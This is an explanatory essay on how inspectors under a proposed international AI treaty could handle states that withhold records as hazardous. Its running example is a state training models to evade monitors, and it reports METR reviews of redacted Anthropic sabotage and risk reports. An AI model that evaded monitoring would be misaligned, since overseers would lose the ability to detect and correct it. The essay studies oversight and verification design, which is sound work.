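The draft also provides for challenge inspections. A state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and officials may search both people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Searching people closes a gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which someone could walk out with a notebook. Both the accused state and the accuser must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, routine monitoring may rely more on automated checks and less on foreign visitors.

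### What the draft leaves unsaid about hazard claims

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but their draft has no procedure for a state that says it can't provide a record safely. It doesn't list acceptable grounds for withholding information, require the state to give reasons or offer alternative means, or name a neutral person who could read the record. They offer the draft as an illustration and leave many details to later annexes.

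The accused state would first have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The dispute would then go to the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. The draft doesn't exclude an accused member from the decision, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also vote to block a challenge inspection on its own territory, which an accused state can't do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each also has a veto over the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to switch off its own chips.

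The draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and says the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If the evasion project were Chinese, any training record that China showed the technical body would go to Washington. China could then say truthfully that disclosure to inspectors meant disclosure to its main competitor. Scher and colleagues want both powers to be able to verify compliance for themselves, and probably neither would join otherwise. But this arrangement makes it easier for a state to justify refusing to share records.

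By contrast, another article denies states access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, and says they may receive summaries of test results. Yet the technical body can demand copies of a model during and after training, and those copies are plainly information it has received. The draft doesn't settle which article prevails.

Each of the evasion project's 20 versions takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, too few to need approval. Together they take 1.2 × 10²³, which is above the ceiling for further training of an older model. The draft counts a large search through different training settings as a single run, so inspectors could argue that the 20 versions should be counted together. If they won that argument, the training would need special permission instead of being free of oversight. The technical body may grant permission for safety evaluations, but the draft doesn't specify what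 records a state must provide to keep it. Teaching models to evade monitors might also fall under separate rules restricting research that would undermine verification.

Mistaking an honest refusal to share records for a violation could have severe consequences. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. On "credible evidence" of such a violation, a state may sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The draft does not specify whether a refusal to share records counts as credible evidence. Where honest states often have reasons to refuse, a refusal would be very weak evidence for launching an air strike.

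### What outside reviewers said about company redactions

Anthropic has let METR read full versions of its risk reports and comment publicly on what the published versions leave out. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons held up, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

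The 2025 cuts were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed from one another, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred and gave two general reasons, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR accepted both reasons but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing evidence on how much more capable the newer models were, because METR's conclusions partly depended on it. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared but did not include the figures.

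In March 2026 METR checked five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have also cited operational security. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable but said Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Only someone who had read the redacted text could have made these small corrections.

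The same review shows that a report can leave out relevant information without redacting anything. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated check of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. It also said that its test of hidden side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. The risk report mentioned neither. METR published both, but it didn't review whether everything Anthropic shared only in correspondence should have been in the report. In one case METR dropped an objection because of a private explanation that readers still can't see. Comparing a redacted report with the full version won't reveal information that was left out of both.

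Even with access, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

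The terms of access also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under terms that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By then Anthropic had announced a more open arrangement, which *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October.

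### The redactions of November 2026

The new arrangement gave METR much more to read, but the public could see much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

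Anthropic has a serious reason for the redaction. Publishing a technique that makes AI research much faster would help every competitor, including careless ones, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI development should count that as a hazard. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. A government could use the same wording about its own laboratory to cover proliferation, national security and commercial secrecy all at once.

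Critics objected that the public had been given a conclusion without the evidence for it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

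The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Admitting the uncertainty would not have revealed a training method. It might have told a competitor that Anthropic's approach was working, but the public version had already revealed that. The omission matters more because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

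The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also regretted the cuts, in a discussion of whether anything might stop the acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz still accepted METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A trusted reviewer's summary persuaded at least this reader, even without most of the evidence.

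A rival government would be harder to persuade. Anthropic invited METR in and decided what METR could publish, whereas a state under suspicion would have to satisfy a reviewer whom its accuser also trusted. The evidence may also be ambiguous. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted the material differently, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

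## Which rules would keep hazard claims from becoming blanket secrecy?

Anthropic and METR could negotiate the terms of each review as they went along. Rival governments would have to agree on rules before either had a particular secret to protect, because afterwards each would argue for whatever rule protected its own secret. Two American precedents show which kinds of rule are likely to work.

### The ban on classifying to hide wrongdoing

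The simplest rule would forbid pretexts outright, and the United States has such a rule for its own secrets. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error," prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. An official who knowingly or negligently breaks these rules faces the same range of penalties as one who leaks a properly classified document, up to removal from the job. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office issued new guidance under it.

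The phrase "in order to" weakens the ban by making it depend on motive. Judges rarely know why an official classified a document, so they ask whether it contains a real secret. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, cites a 2018 ruling on State Department documents. The court held that even embarrassing passages could stay secret because they were properly classified "independent of any desire to avoid embarrassment".

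The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned similarly about the CIA's interrogation of detainees. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court held that records of interrogation techniques could be properly classified even if the techniques were illegal, and cited its own 1980 ruling on illegal surveillance. The judges also found it plausible that disclosure would make the CIA's work harder, according to the Department of Justice's summary.

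These rulings make some sense in domestic cases, since the file on an illegal operation may also name an informer who did nothing wrong. The same approach would ruin an arms control treaty, because a state that built a forbidden weapon would nearly always have a genuine secret in the same file and could use it to withhold the evidence of the breach.

Enforcement has also been weak. In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO, complained to the office about an internal National Security Agency document that prosecutors had used to indict a former agency official, Thomas Drake, under the Espionage Act. Leonard said officials had justified the document's secrecy with an incorrect account of what it revealed. John Fitzpatrick, then ISOO's director, found no violation and dismissed the complaint in December 2012. Leonard replied that no official had ever been held accountable for abusing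 the classification system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed*. Fitzpatrick conceded that overclassification was "less generally policed against" than leaks.

The ban may still do some good. It gives honest officials something to cite when a superior wants to hide a mistake, and nobody can count the documents that stayed unclassified for that reason. An AI agreement should include a similar ban but rely mainly on rules whose breach an inspector can detect without knowing anyone's motive.

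### The Vaughn index

In the early 1970s a law professor, Robert Vaughn, asked for the US Civil Service Commission's reports on how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, claiming three exemptions from disclosure and supporting them with an official's sworn opinion that the reports were exempt. The trial judge accepted this, but the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973).

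An honest agency might claim more secrecy than it needs because it loses very little by refusing and gains little by disclosing. If it withholds a huge number of documents, it can point to a few passages that clearly deserve protection and persuade an overworked judge that the rest are the same. Inspectors who receive a single hazard claim for an entire laboratory archive would be in the same position as that judge.

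The court required agencies to justify their claims in reasonable detail, divide long documents into parts, and link each part to the reason for withholding it. Lawyers call the result a *Vaughn index*. The judges thought an agency could usually write one without revealing the secret. For large cases, they suggested that the trial judge appoint a *special master*, an outside examiner, to read the documents and evaluate the agency's claims. The D.C. Circuit later repeated that the index must cover all withheld material.

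In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) tested how much the quality of these explanations matters when the records are classified. Perlin graded the government's submissions, including any index, in 106 rulings without first looking at the outcome.

| Quality of the government's explanation | Rulings | Secrecy upheld | Left undecided | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
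| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

The quality of the explanation made no statistically significant difference. With only 21 rulings in the bottom group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and some badly explained secrets were surely real. But judges can ask for a better explanation when they receive an inadequate one, and few did. Perlin also found that judges justify accepting new weak explanations by citing those that earlier courts accepted, so standards can slip over time.

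An index can also fail to show what a document is. The Washington Post sued for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, a total of 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. Seven years into the case, a special master examined a sample and questioned some of the withholding. The Defense Department looked again and released several documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. Its index had not shown that this document was a published article.

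### Who may read, and on what grounds

Nine rules would cover most of the abuses seen so far. In the sample clauses, *restricting* a record means showing it only to a few named inspectors, under supervision and without copies. The numbers are illustrative.

> A party may restrict hazardous information, but may not withhold it from the inspectorate as a whole.

This clause would stop a state from refusing inspection on the grounds that publication would be dangerous. Inspectors wouldn't have to read everything they were entitled to, and they would often be wise not to. A determined state would accept the clause and then object to every inspector proposed, so each party should get only a few objections before the inspectorate chooses. An honest state would still face a real risk, because even one supervised reader can remember a training technique.

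A party may restrict a record only on grounds of proliferation risk, national security or commercial secrecy, and it must describe the harm that wider access would cause. The party's own classification of the record does not count as a ground.

A closed list rules out claims that cite only "safety and security". It also leaves out physical danger, which can only delay a visit. The American order also has a closed list, of eight categories, and requires the classifying official to be able to describe the damage. But one category is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, which could include almost any advanced AI project. Information need only "pertain" to a category, and the Department of Justice's guide quotes a court calling that "not a very demanding verb".

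The last sentence of the clause matters because a government can classify whatever it likes. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. American records of these tests may therefore be secret from the start, whatever they contain. A cheating state could still choose the vaguest permitted ground and describe the harm in stock phrases. An honest state might discover a hazard the drafters hadn't foreseen and have to withhold the information under a ground that fits badly until the parties amended the list.

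> A party may not, on any ground, restrict information about a project's existence, purpose, responsible officials or total computing use, or about what happened to any model it produced. Every inspector assigned to the project may know these facts.

With these facts, inspectors know what to ask about. The clause would forbid omissions like those of the three American biodefence projects. A state could evade the clause by splitting one project into several unremarkable ones or by not declaring it at all. Disclosure rules can't reveal undeclared projects, so inspectors would need a separate check on the chips.

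*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one such check. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work itself. For an honest state, the main drawback is that named officials become easier for foreign spies to find.

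### Logs and alternative means

The party keeps the full text of each restricted passage and records its length, its subject, the ground claimed, the expected harm and the official who decided. If the record is more than 30 days late, the restriction lapses.

This *redaction log* is a Vaughn index with a deadline. It stops a single claim from covering a whole archive, and naming the responsible official gives that person a reason to be careful. The American order also requires a named classifier and a brief reason, but lets officials omit these details if including them would reveal more secrets. A treaty could avoid that exception by requiring two logs, a short one for member governments and a complete one for the inspectorate.

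A cheating state would write accurate but uninformative entries, as the Defense Department did with the news report, or keep the worst facts out of the records. The deadline deals with another tactic, understaffing the office that writes the log and blaming the delay on a backlog. But backlogs can also be real. Full-time freedom-of-information staff at 25 US departments and agencies fell by 16% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years while backlogs rose by 27%, according to OGIS, the federal office that monitors such requests. An honest state would have to pay for enough staff to meet the deadline.

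It would also worry about what the log reveals, since a list of 400 restricted passages by subject would give readers a fairly good outline of a research programme.

> A party that restricts a record must offer other evidence on the same question within 14 days. If the inspectorate finds the offer inadequate, it proposes two alternatives, and the party must accept one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state only to make a reasonable effort to provide alternative means of showing compliance, so a state can try, fail and leave the question open. A stricter rule would require the alternative to settle the question. The obvious way for a state to evade that rule is to offer evidence that couldn't reveal the breach, so the inspectorate needs the power to reject such evidence.

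*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods that might serve as alternative means for AI. Inspectors could re-run part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. But most of the methods needed years of further development, and the enclaves in existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Interviews and whistleblower programmes were more promising in the short term because they had strong precedents. An honest state could suffer under this clause if every adequate alternative revealed the secret, as would have happened with Britain's depleted stocks in 1932.

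### Limits on how much and how long

> For each project, a party may restrict records bearing on at most two of the inspectorate's questions. Any further restriction goes to review immediately.

This clause, probably the weakest of the nine rules, adapts the nuclear test ban treaty's caps to documents by counting questions instead of pages. It stops a state from calling everything about a project hazardous, but a cheating state would use its two restrictions on the questions that would expose it. A state whose project consists mostly of dangerous material would exceed the cap without cheating, so exceeding it should lead to a review and not count as a breach.

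Every restriction ends after 12 months unless the party gives current reasons for renewing it and a reviewer agrees. When it ends, the whole inspectorate may read the record.

An expiry date stops a hazard claim from continuing after the hazard has ended, for example after somebody fixes a software flaw. The American classification order sets a default of ten years, allows up to 25, and forbids indefinite classification. It makes exceptions for human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

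In practice American secrets often last longer. In an August notice, ISOO (2026) lists approved exemptions from automatic declassification at 25, 50 and 75 years. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, has complained that records related to the attacks of 11 September 2001 remain classified more than two decades later, against the wishes of the 9/11 Commission. Any of these periods would be too long to be useful for AI, where a year-old training run may already be obsolete. With annual renewal, a cheating state would copy the previous year's reasons, while an honest state would have to keep renewing protection for a pathogen protocol that may be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now.

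### Consequences and witnesses

If a party does not support its claim within 60 days, or a reviewer rejects it, the project loses its status as exempt research. Work stops until the party supplies the evidence. Work also pauses while any claim remains unresolved after 14 days.

This is the strongest rule because it works without proof of bad faith, as the approval rules in the MIRI draft do. Without the pause, a state could exploit the 60-day deadline, since a 100-day project would be more than half finished by then. A state could also stop the registered project and continue the work elsewhere, so the check on chips is again essential.

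An honest state could suffer a serious loss if it had to abandon research on detecting dangerous models because it couldn't safely prove what it was doing. A rival could also slow that research with frivolous challenges. But a mistaken ruling would only stop a project, not bring sanctions or an air strike.

> No party may punish a person who in good faith tells the inspectorate that a hazard claim is false or excessive. Duties of secrecy do not prevent such a report. The person may describe a record and where to find it, but may not remove a copy.

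This clause protects the insiders who can expose a false claim. The ban on copies settles a point that the MIRI draft leaves open, but it also means the state might destroy the record before inspectors ask for it. The American order directs staff to challenge classifications they think improper, forbids retribution and provides for an impartial review, but the whole process stays inside the executive branch. A state determined to withhold information would keep the team small and punish informants on an unrelated charge. The clause would also require honest states to tolerate false reports from resentful employees and perhaps from foreign agents.

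### The rules applied to the evasion project

Suppose these rules had applied to the state that was training models to evade monitoring. Its original claim, that the training records were too hazardous even for inspectors, would fail under the first rule. The state could still let only two named inspectors see the transcripts of successful evasions, the scoring rule and the weights. The log would list each restricted item and the official responsible. The state could offer the safer records, such as the makeup of the training data, as alternative means. If it refused, the project would stop.

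The rules would work much less well against a state that supplied all the required information but falsified some of it. The computing left over from the declared training, about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, would be enough for a training run four times the MIRI draft's ban threshold. The state could claim that it had spent all of this computing on test runs and produce a false log of them.

Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the logged test runs. If a fraction *f* of the logged runs were false and each re-run reliably exposed a false one, *n* re-runs would catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use about a quarter of the unexplained computing. If false entries therefore made up a quarter of the log, ten re-runs would expose at least one about 94% of the time. But the inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted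 with the models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The rules would also fail if someone copied the finished models. A state can log the deletion of 20 sets of weights and keep a copy on a disk in another city. Inspectors could search declared data centres for it, but they can't prove that no copy exists anywhere.

A third failure could occur even if nobody lies. A scoring rule used to train a model to evade monitors might, with small changes, also make the model better at many other tasks. The rule would be correctly logged as part of the evasion research, but either of the two inspectors might recognise its wider use and take that knowledge home.

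### Would inspectors leak, and would anyone sign?

Inspectors do sometimes spy, and American intelligence used UNSCOM to do so. Supervised reading and a short list of names reduce the danger and make a leak easier to trace. The added risk also depends on how safe the secret was before. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. If a rival's spies can already get into a laboratory, keeping out two inspectors protects little. This argument weakens as laboratories become more secure. Spying also remains a serious objection when the secret is an idea that fits into a sentence, particularly if the inspector works for the rival.

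The objection that leading states won't sign is harder to answer. Belfield proposes to reward membership with access to advanced chips, which countries without an internationally certified system of AI regulation couldn't import. This is conceivable because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. The restriction would give most importing countries a strong reason to join, but not the United States, which already uses export controls to decide who gets such chips. It would also give China another reason to make its own.

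Even under the American order, an agency head who thinks that showing ISOO some category of information would be exceptionally risky can ask the president to deny access, and ISOO has no access while it waits for an answer. A government that won't commit to showing its own oversight office every secret is unlikely to promise that to a foreign inspectorate. The objection holds against the full set of rules, but it is weaker against the fixed facts, the log and the expiry dates, which resemble duties that the United States already imposes on its own agencies. Washington and Beijing might accept those first if each wanted to see the other's work more than it wanted to hide its own.

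For most hazardous records, inspectors need only scores, dates and computing totals, so they don't have to read the hazardous material itself. The exception is a record of training methods under an agreement that bans new methods, because a summary written by the suspected state wouldn't settle whether it had complied. Some people will argue that certain knowledge is too dangerous for any inspector to see. But the state's own researchers already have it, so they would have to show that one more reader adds too much risk.

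Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that both sides trust might one day examine such material and report only its conclusion. AI systems are now capable enough to make this worth trying, but two rival governments would still have to trust the same system. Until they do, the objection still holds for this kind of record, and the parties would have to leave such a project unverified or forbid it. Forbidding it is the safer default unless the state can name at least one reader whom its rival would also accept.

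## Who should rule on disputed redactions under an AI agreement?

Researchers who design AI agreements have written little about who should settle disputes over secrecy. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, lists resolving disputes among the tasks of an agreement's institutions but covers only the technical mechanisms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes an impartial "arbitration authority" for disputes over access to information, but these are disputes between AI companies and the organisations that check them. A government can make a company obey an arbitrator, but nobody can make the United States or China obey one, so an adjudicator between them would depend on both seeing more benefit in following its rulings than in ignoring them.

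Under rules like those sketched for the evasion project, a few named inspectors can read any restricted record. The adjudicator decides whether the rest of the inspectorate should also see it, and whether the other evidence offered settles the question.

### Six candidates

The ratings here are judgments, since no body has yet done this job for AI.

| Adjudicator | Access to the material | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Added risk of a leak | Deadlock or defiance |
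|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claiming state | Complete | Immediate | High | None | None | No deadlock, but nobody can overrule it |
| The agency's head | Whatever inspectors get | Days | High, through staff | Moderate | Moderate | No deadlock, but the state may refuse |
| A political council | Mostly summaries | Weeks, or never | Low | Low | High | A veto can block any decision, but the council can impose penalties |
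| A standing technical panel | Full text, on site | Weeks | High | Fairly high | Moderate, since experts remember ideas | An odd number prevents ties, but others must enforce |
| A judge sitting in private | Full text | Weeks or months | Low without an adviser | High | Low | No deadlock, but others must enforce |
| A neutral third state | Full text, if both sides agree | Weeks | Varies | Open to pressure from both sides | Moderate, since it may use what it learns | It may withdraw |

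The claiming state has to make the initial decision to redact, because someone must withhold the text while the dispute is being resolved. If that state also made the final decision, the redaction provision would become a self-judging clause.

The agency's head could act within days but would be ruling on a challenge from the agency's own inspectors. The head also needs the largest members' support for the budget and reappointment. The head is therefore better suited to issuing temporary orders, such as a pause in the work, than final rulings.

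Of the candidates, a political council is the worst judge of facts, but it is the only one that can impose serious penalties. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues want few members because a small council can change the agreement quickly, and they expect other powerful states to join over time. Speed is useful for adjusting a computing threshold, but it doesn't help settle a dispute over a redacted training log. Adding members wouldn't remove the veto as long as the council acts by consensus.

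A judge working alone probably couldn't tell whether a scoring rule only helps models evade monitors or would improve almost any model, but technical experts could. However, many of the best-qualified experts work for companies that would profit from the redacted material. Barring experts from working for such companies for a few years after they serve would help a little, though it would also put off good candidates.

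A neutral government could supply experts and a secure building. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has already tested a proprietary American model. But a neutral government might want the training technique for itself, and both great powers control things it needs, such as advanced chips or export markets.

A combination looks better than any single candidate. The two governments could agree in advance on a list of perhaps 15 judges and experts, with each side allowed to strike a limited number of names. A judge and two technical experts would hear each case, with the judge as chair. None of them could be a national of the accusing or the claiming state, which excludes a lot of the world's expertise but leaves enough elsewhere. The council could overturn a ruling only if the United States and China both agreed, so neither could protect itself alone. The list is the obvious weak point, because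 a government that expects to cheat can quarrel over names for years.

### From claim to consequence

A workable procedure might run as follows. The deadlines are illustrative and fit the rules already described.

- Day 0: The state restricts the records, files its redaction log and deposits a digital fingerprint of each passage, a short code that would expose any later change to the text. If the log is still missing on day 30, the restriction lapses.
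- Day 7: The inspectorate accepts or challenges each restriction. If it does nothing, the restriction stands until it expires.
- Day 14: The state must have offered other evidence. If a challenge is still open, the agency's head orders a pause and inspectors confirm that the chips are idle.
- Day 21: The inspectorate accepts the offer or proposes two alternatives. The state has a week to choose one.
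- Day 28: If the dispute continues, three panel members begin reading at the site, under supervision and without taking copies.
- Day 42: The panel rules on each passage it has read. It may uphold the restriction, release part of the passage or release all of it to the inspectorate. The state gets the full reasons, and member governments get a version without the secrets.
- Day 49: The state complies or asks three other members of the list to look again.
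- Day 60: If the state has lost and still refuses, the project is no longer exempt research and its chips must stay off.

The second look on day 49 protects honest states from the occasional wrong ruling. It has to be quick, because otherwise every losing state would request it in order to gain time.

The duty to produce records should bind contractors as well as the government. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside software company for data and failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely records. A government whose AI project runs in a private laboratory could also claim, perhaps truthfully, that it depends on a company for the records.

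The panel can't force a state to grant access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option is safer for AI because it lets the agency shut down the project for breaking the procedure without declaring that the state was building a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This is a sensible check on heavier penalties such as sanctions, but it would bring back the veto if it applied to orders to switch off the project's own chips.

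### The evasion project before the panel

Suppose the state that is training models to evade monitoring restricts its transcripts, scoring rule and weights on the first day. The inspectorate accepts that all three are dangerous. It challenges the restriction on the testing records, because only those records can show how the state used the computing that its declared training doesn't account for.

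The state offers a list of the people who received its results. The list contains no information about computing, so the inspectorate proposes either re-running a sample of the tests in a data centre that both sides trust or having the state hand over the number, date and length of every test. After the state refuses both, saying that even test lengths would reveal how the evasion works, the panel reads the records.

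The panel might well find that the state is partly right. It upholds the restrictions on notes that explain why a particular trick succeeded in a test, but releases the dates and lengths. Another paragraph describes an evasion technique and mentions, in its last line, that a copy of the model went to a team building a commercial system. The panel releases that line to the inspectorate and leaves the technique blacked out. The state must now explain the transfer or lose the exemption, and nobody outside the panel and the few named inspectors has learned how to evade a monitor.

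### When nobody decides

The panel might fail to rule because a member falls ill, a government withdraws its consent to the list, or the state won't open the building. The default rule then determines what happens.

| If there is no decision | Result for an honest state | Result for a cheating state | Who gains by blocking a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction stands and work continues | It keeps its secret and finishes its research | It finishes the forbidden run | The claiming state |
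| The restriction stands and work stops | It keeps its secret but loses time, perhaps the whole project | It keeps the evidence hidden but can't finish on those chips | The accuser |
| The whole inspectorate may read the record | It finishes its research but a rival may learn the secret | It must show the evidence, forge it or openly refuse | The accuser, if it wants the secret |

Stopping work during a dispute could catch a forbidden run before it reaches the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At half speed, 1,000 H100 chips perform about 4.3 × 10²² operations a day and would reach the threshold in just over 23 days. A pause on day 14 would catch the run at about 60% of the threshold. If work continued until day 60, the chips could perform about 2.6 times the threshold. A state could still evade the pause by starting the run well before making its claim, so inspectors should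 ask for records in the project's first week.

The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ operations on further training of older models. These chips could exceed that cap in under three days, which is too fast for any practical deadline to protect it, so only approval in advance would help.

But a complete stop would let the accuser shut down a rival's research on detecting dangerous models, which everyone might need, by stalling the panel. A partial pause would remove most of that advantage. The declared training needs fewer than 30 of the 1,000 chips for the full 100 days. If the state could keep 30 running during a deadlock, it could finish that training in about 94 days, while a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations on those 30 chips would take more than two years. The honest team would have to postpone most of its testing. If the breach is a new training method, a full stop is still the better default,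 because researchers can develop one on very few chips and a partial pause would give no protection.

### Checking without spreading the secret

Before it rules, the panel needs to know that the passage it reads is the one the state originally restricted. The fingerprint is a *cryptographic commitment*. The state puts the passage and a long random number through a *hash function*, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter produces a different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find another text that produces the same one. The state deposits the string and keeps the passage. When it later gives the panel the passage and the random number, the panel recomputes the string and checks that it matches the one deposited.

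The random number stops people from guessing the passage. Without it, if a passage contained only a test score between 0 and 100, an inspector could compute all 101 possible strings and look for the match.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a system for North Korea to declare its nuclear sites without revealing them all at once. The United States wanted a full list at the outset, and North Korea feared handing over a list of targets. The scheme lays a grid of 151,200 points over the country and commits to an entry for every point, including the empty ones. It then hashes the resulting strings together in pairs and repeats this until a single string represents the whole declaration. North Korean diplomats could bring that string to the talks on a piece of paper and reveal the sites one at a time.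 Proving that an entry belongs to the declaration takes only the strings along its branch, about ten for a set of 1,000 redactions.

The scheme also helps with checking tips. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could give the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the site was in the declaration. If it wasn't, a special inspection would follow. Under an AI agreement, if a whistleblower told inspectors about a transfer of weights, they could ask the state to open the entry for that date.

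For claims that nobody has a particular reason to doubt, the panel can open a random sample on site. Suppose a log lists 1,000 redactions, of which 20 are improper, and the panel opens 100. The chance that all 100 are proper is the number of ways to choose 100 from the 980 proper ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 100 from all 1,000, or about 12%. The panel therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one improper redaction.

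| Improper redactions among 1,000 | Panel opens 50 | Panel opens 100 | Panel opens 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 65% | 88% | 99.9% |

Opening redacted passages at random works well against a state that redacts carelessly or excessively, but it can easily miss a single decisive line, so the panel should also pick some passages itself. Random opening also reduces secrecy, because panel members would read all 100 passages opened in the example, about 98 of which would be properly restricted.

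A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered a text since the deposit, but not that the text was true or the record complete. A state could write a false testing log, deposit its fingerprint and disclose the log months later, and the two would still match. Philippe and colleagues rely on physical inspections to catch such falsification.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that gives another reason to trust the underlying records. Each warhead has a chain of cryptographic commitments, one for every move or repair, and at regular intervals the other country can ask to see chosen fields, such as a past location. Each update comes with a mathematical proof that it follows the treaty's rules, and the proof does not reveal the update's contents. In tests, producing the proof took about 33 minutes and checking it took less than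 25 milliseconds. Each commitment uses both an American and a Russian hash function, so neither government has to rely on the other's. The wider project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

All of this assumes accurate inventories. Perry argues that both countries keep theirs accurate because a false second database could lead them to lose track of a warhead. This argument is weaker for AI because, although engineers need correct logs to restart a crashed training run, keeping a false copy for inspectors would endanger nobody. Depositing fingerprints automatically every day would at least force the state to invent any false records before it knew what the inspectors would ask.

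### Devices that give only a verdict

A machine could in principle read the secret and show the inspectors only the answer. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on such devices for warheads, called information barriers, since about 1990. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain that the host must be sure the device can't leak the measurement, while the inspector must be sure it contains no hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass. They found that no device had met both requirements after about thirty years of research.

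Their own solution was a prototype built around an Apple IIe, an old computer whose processor has about 4,200 transistors and dates from before anyone would have thought to sabotage it for this purpose. The prototype could detect small differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

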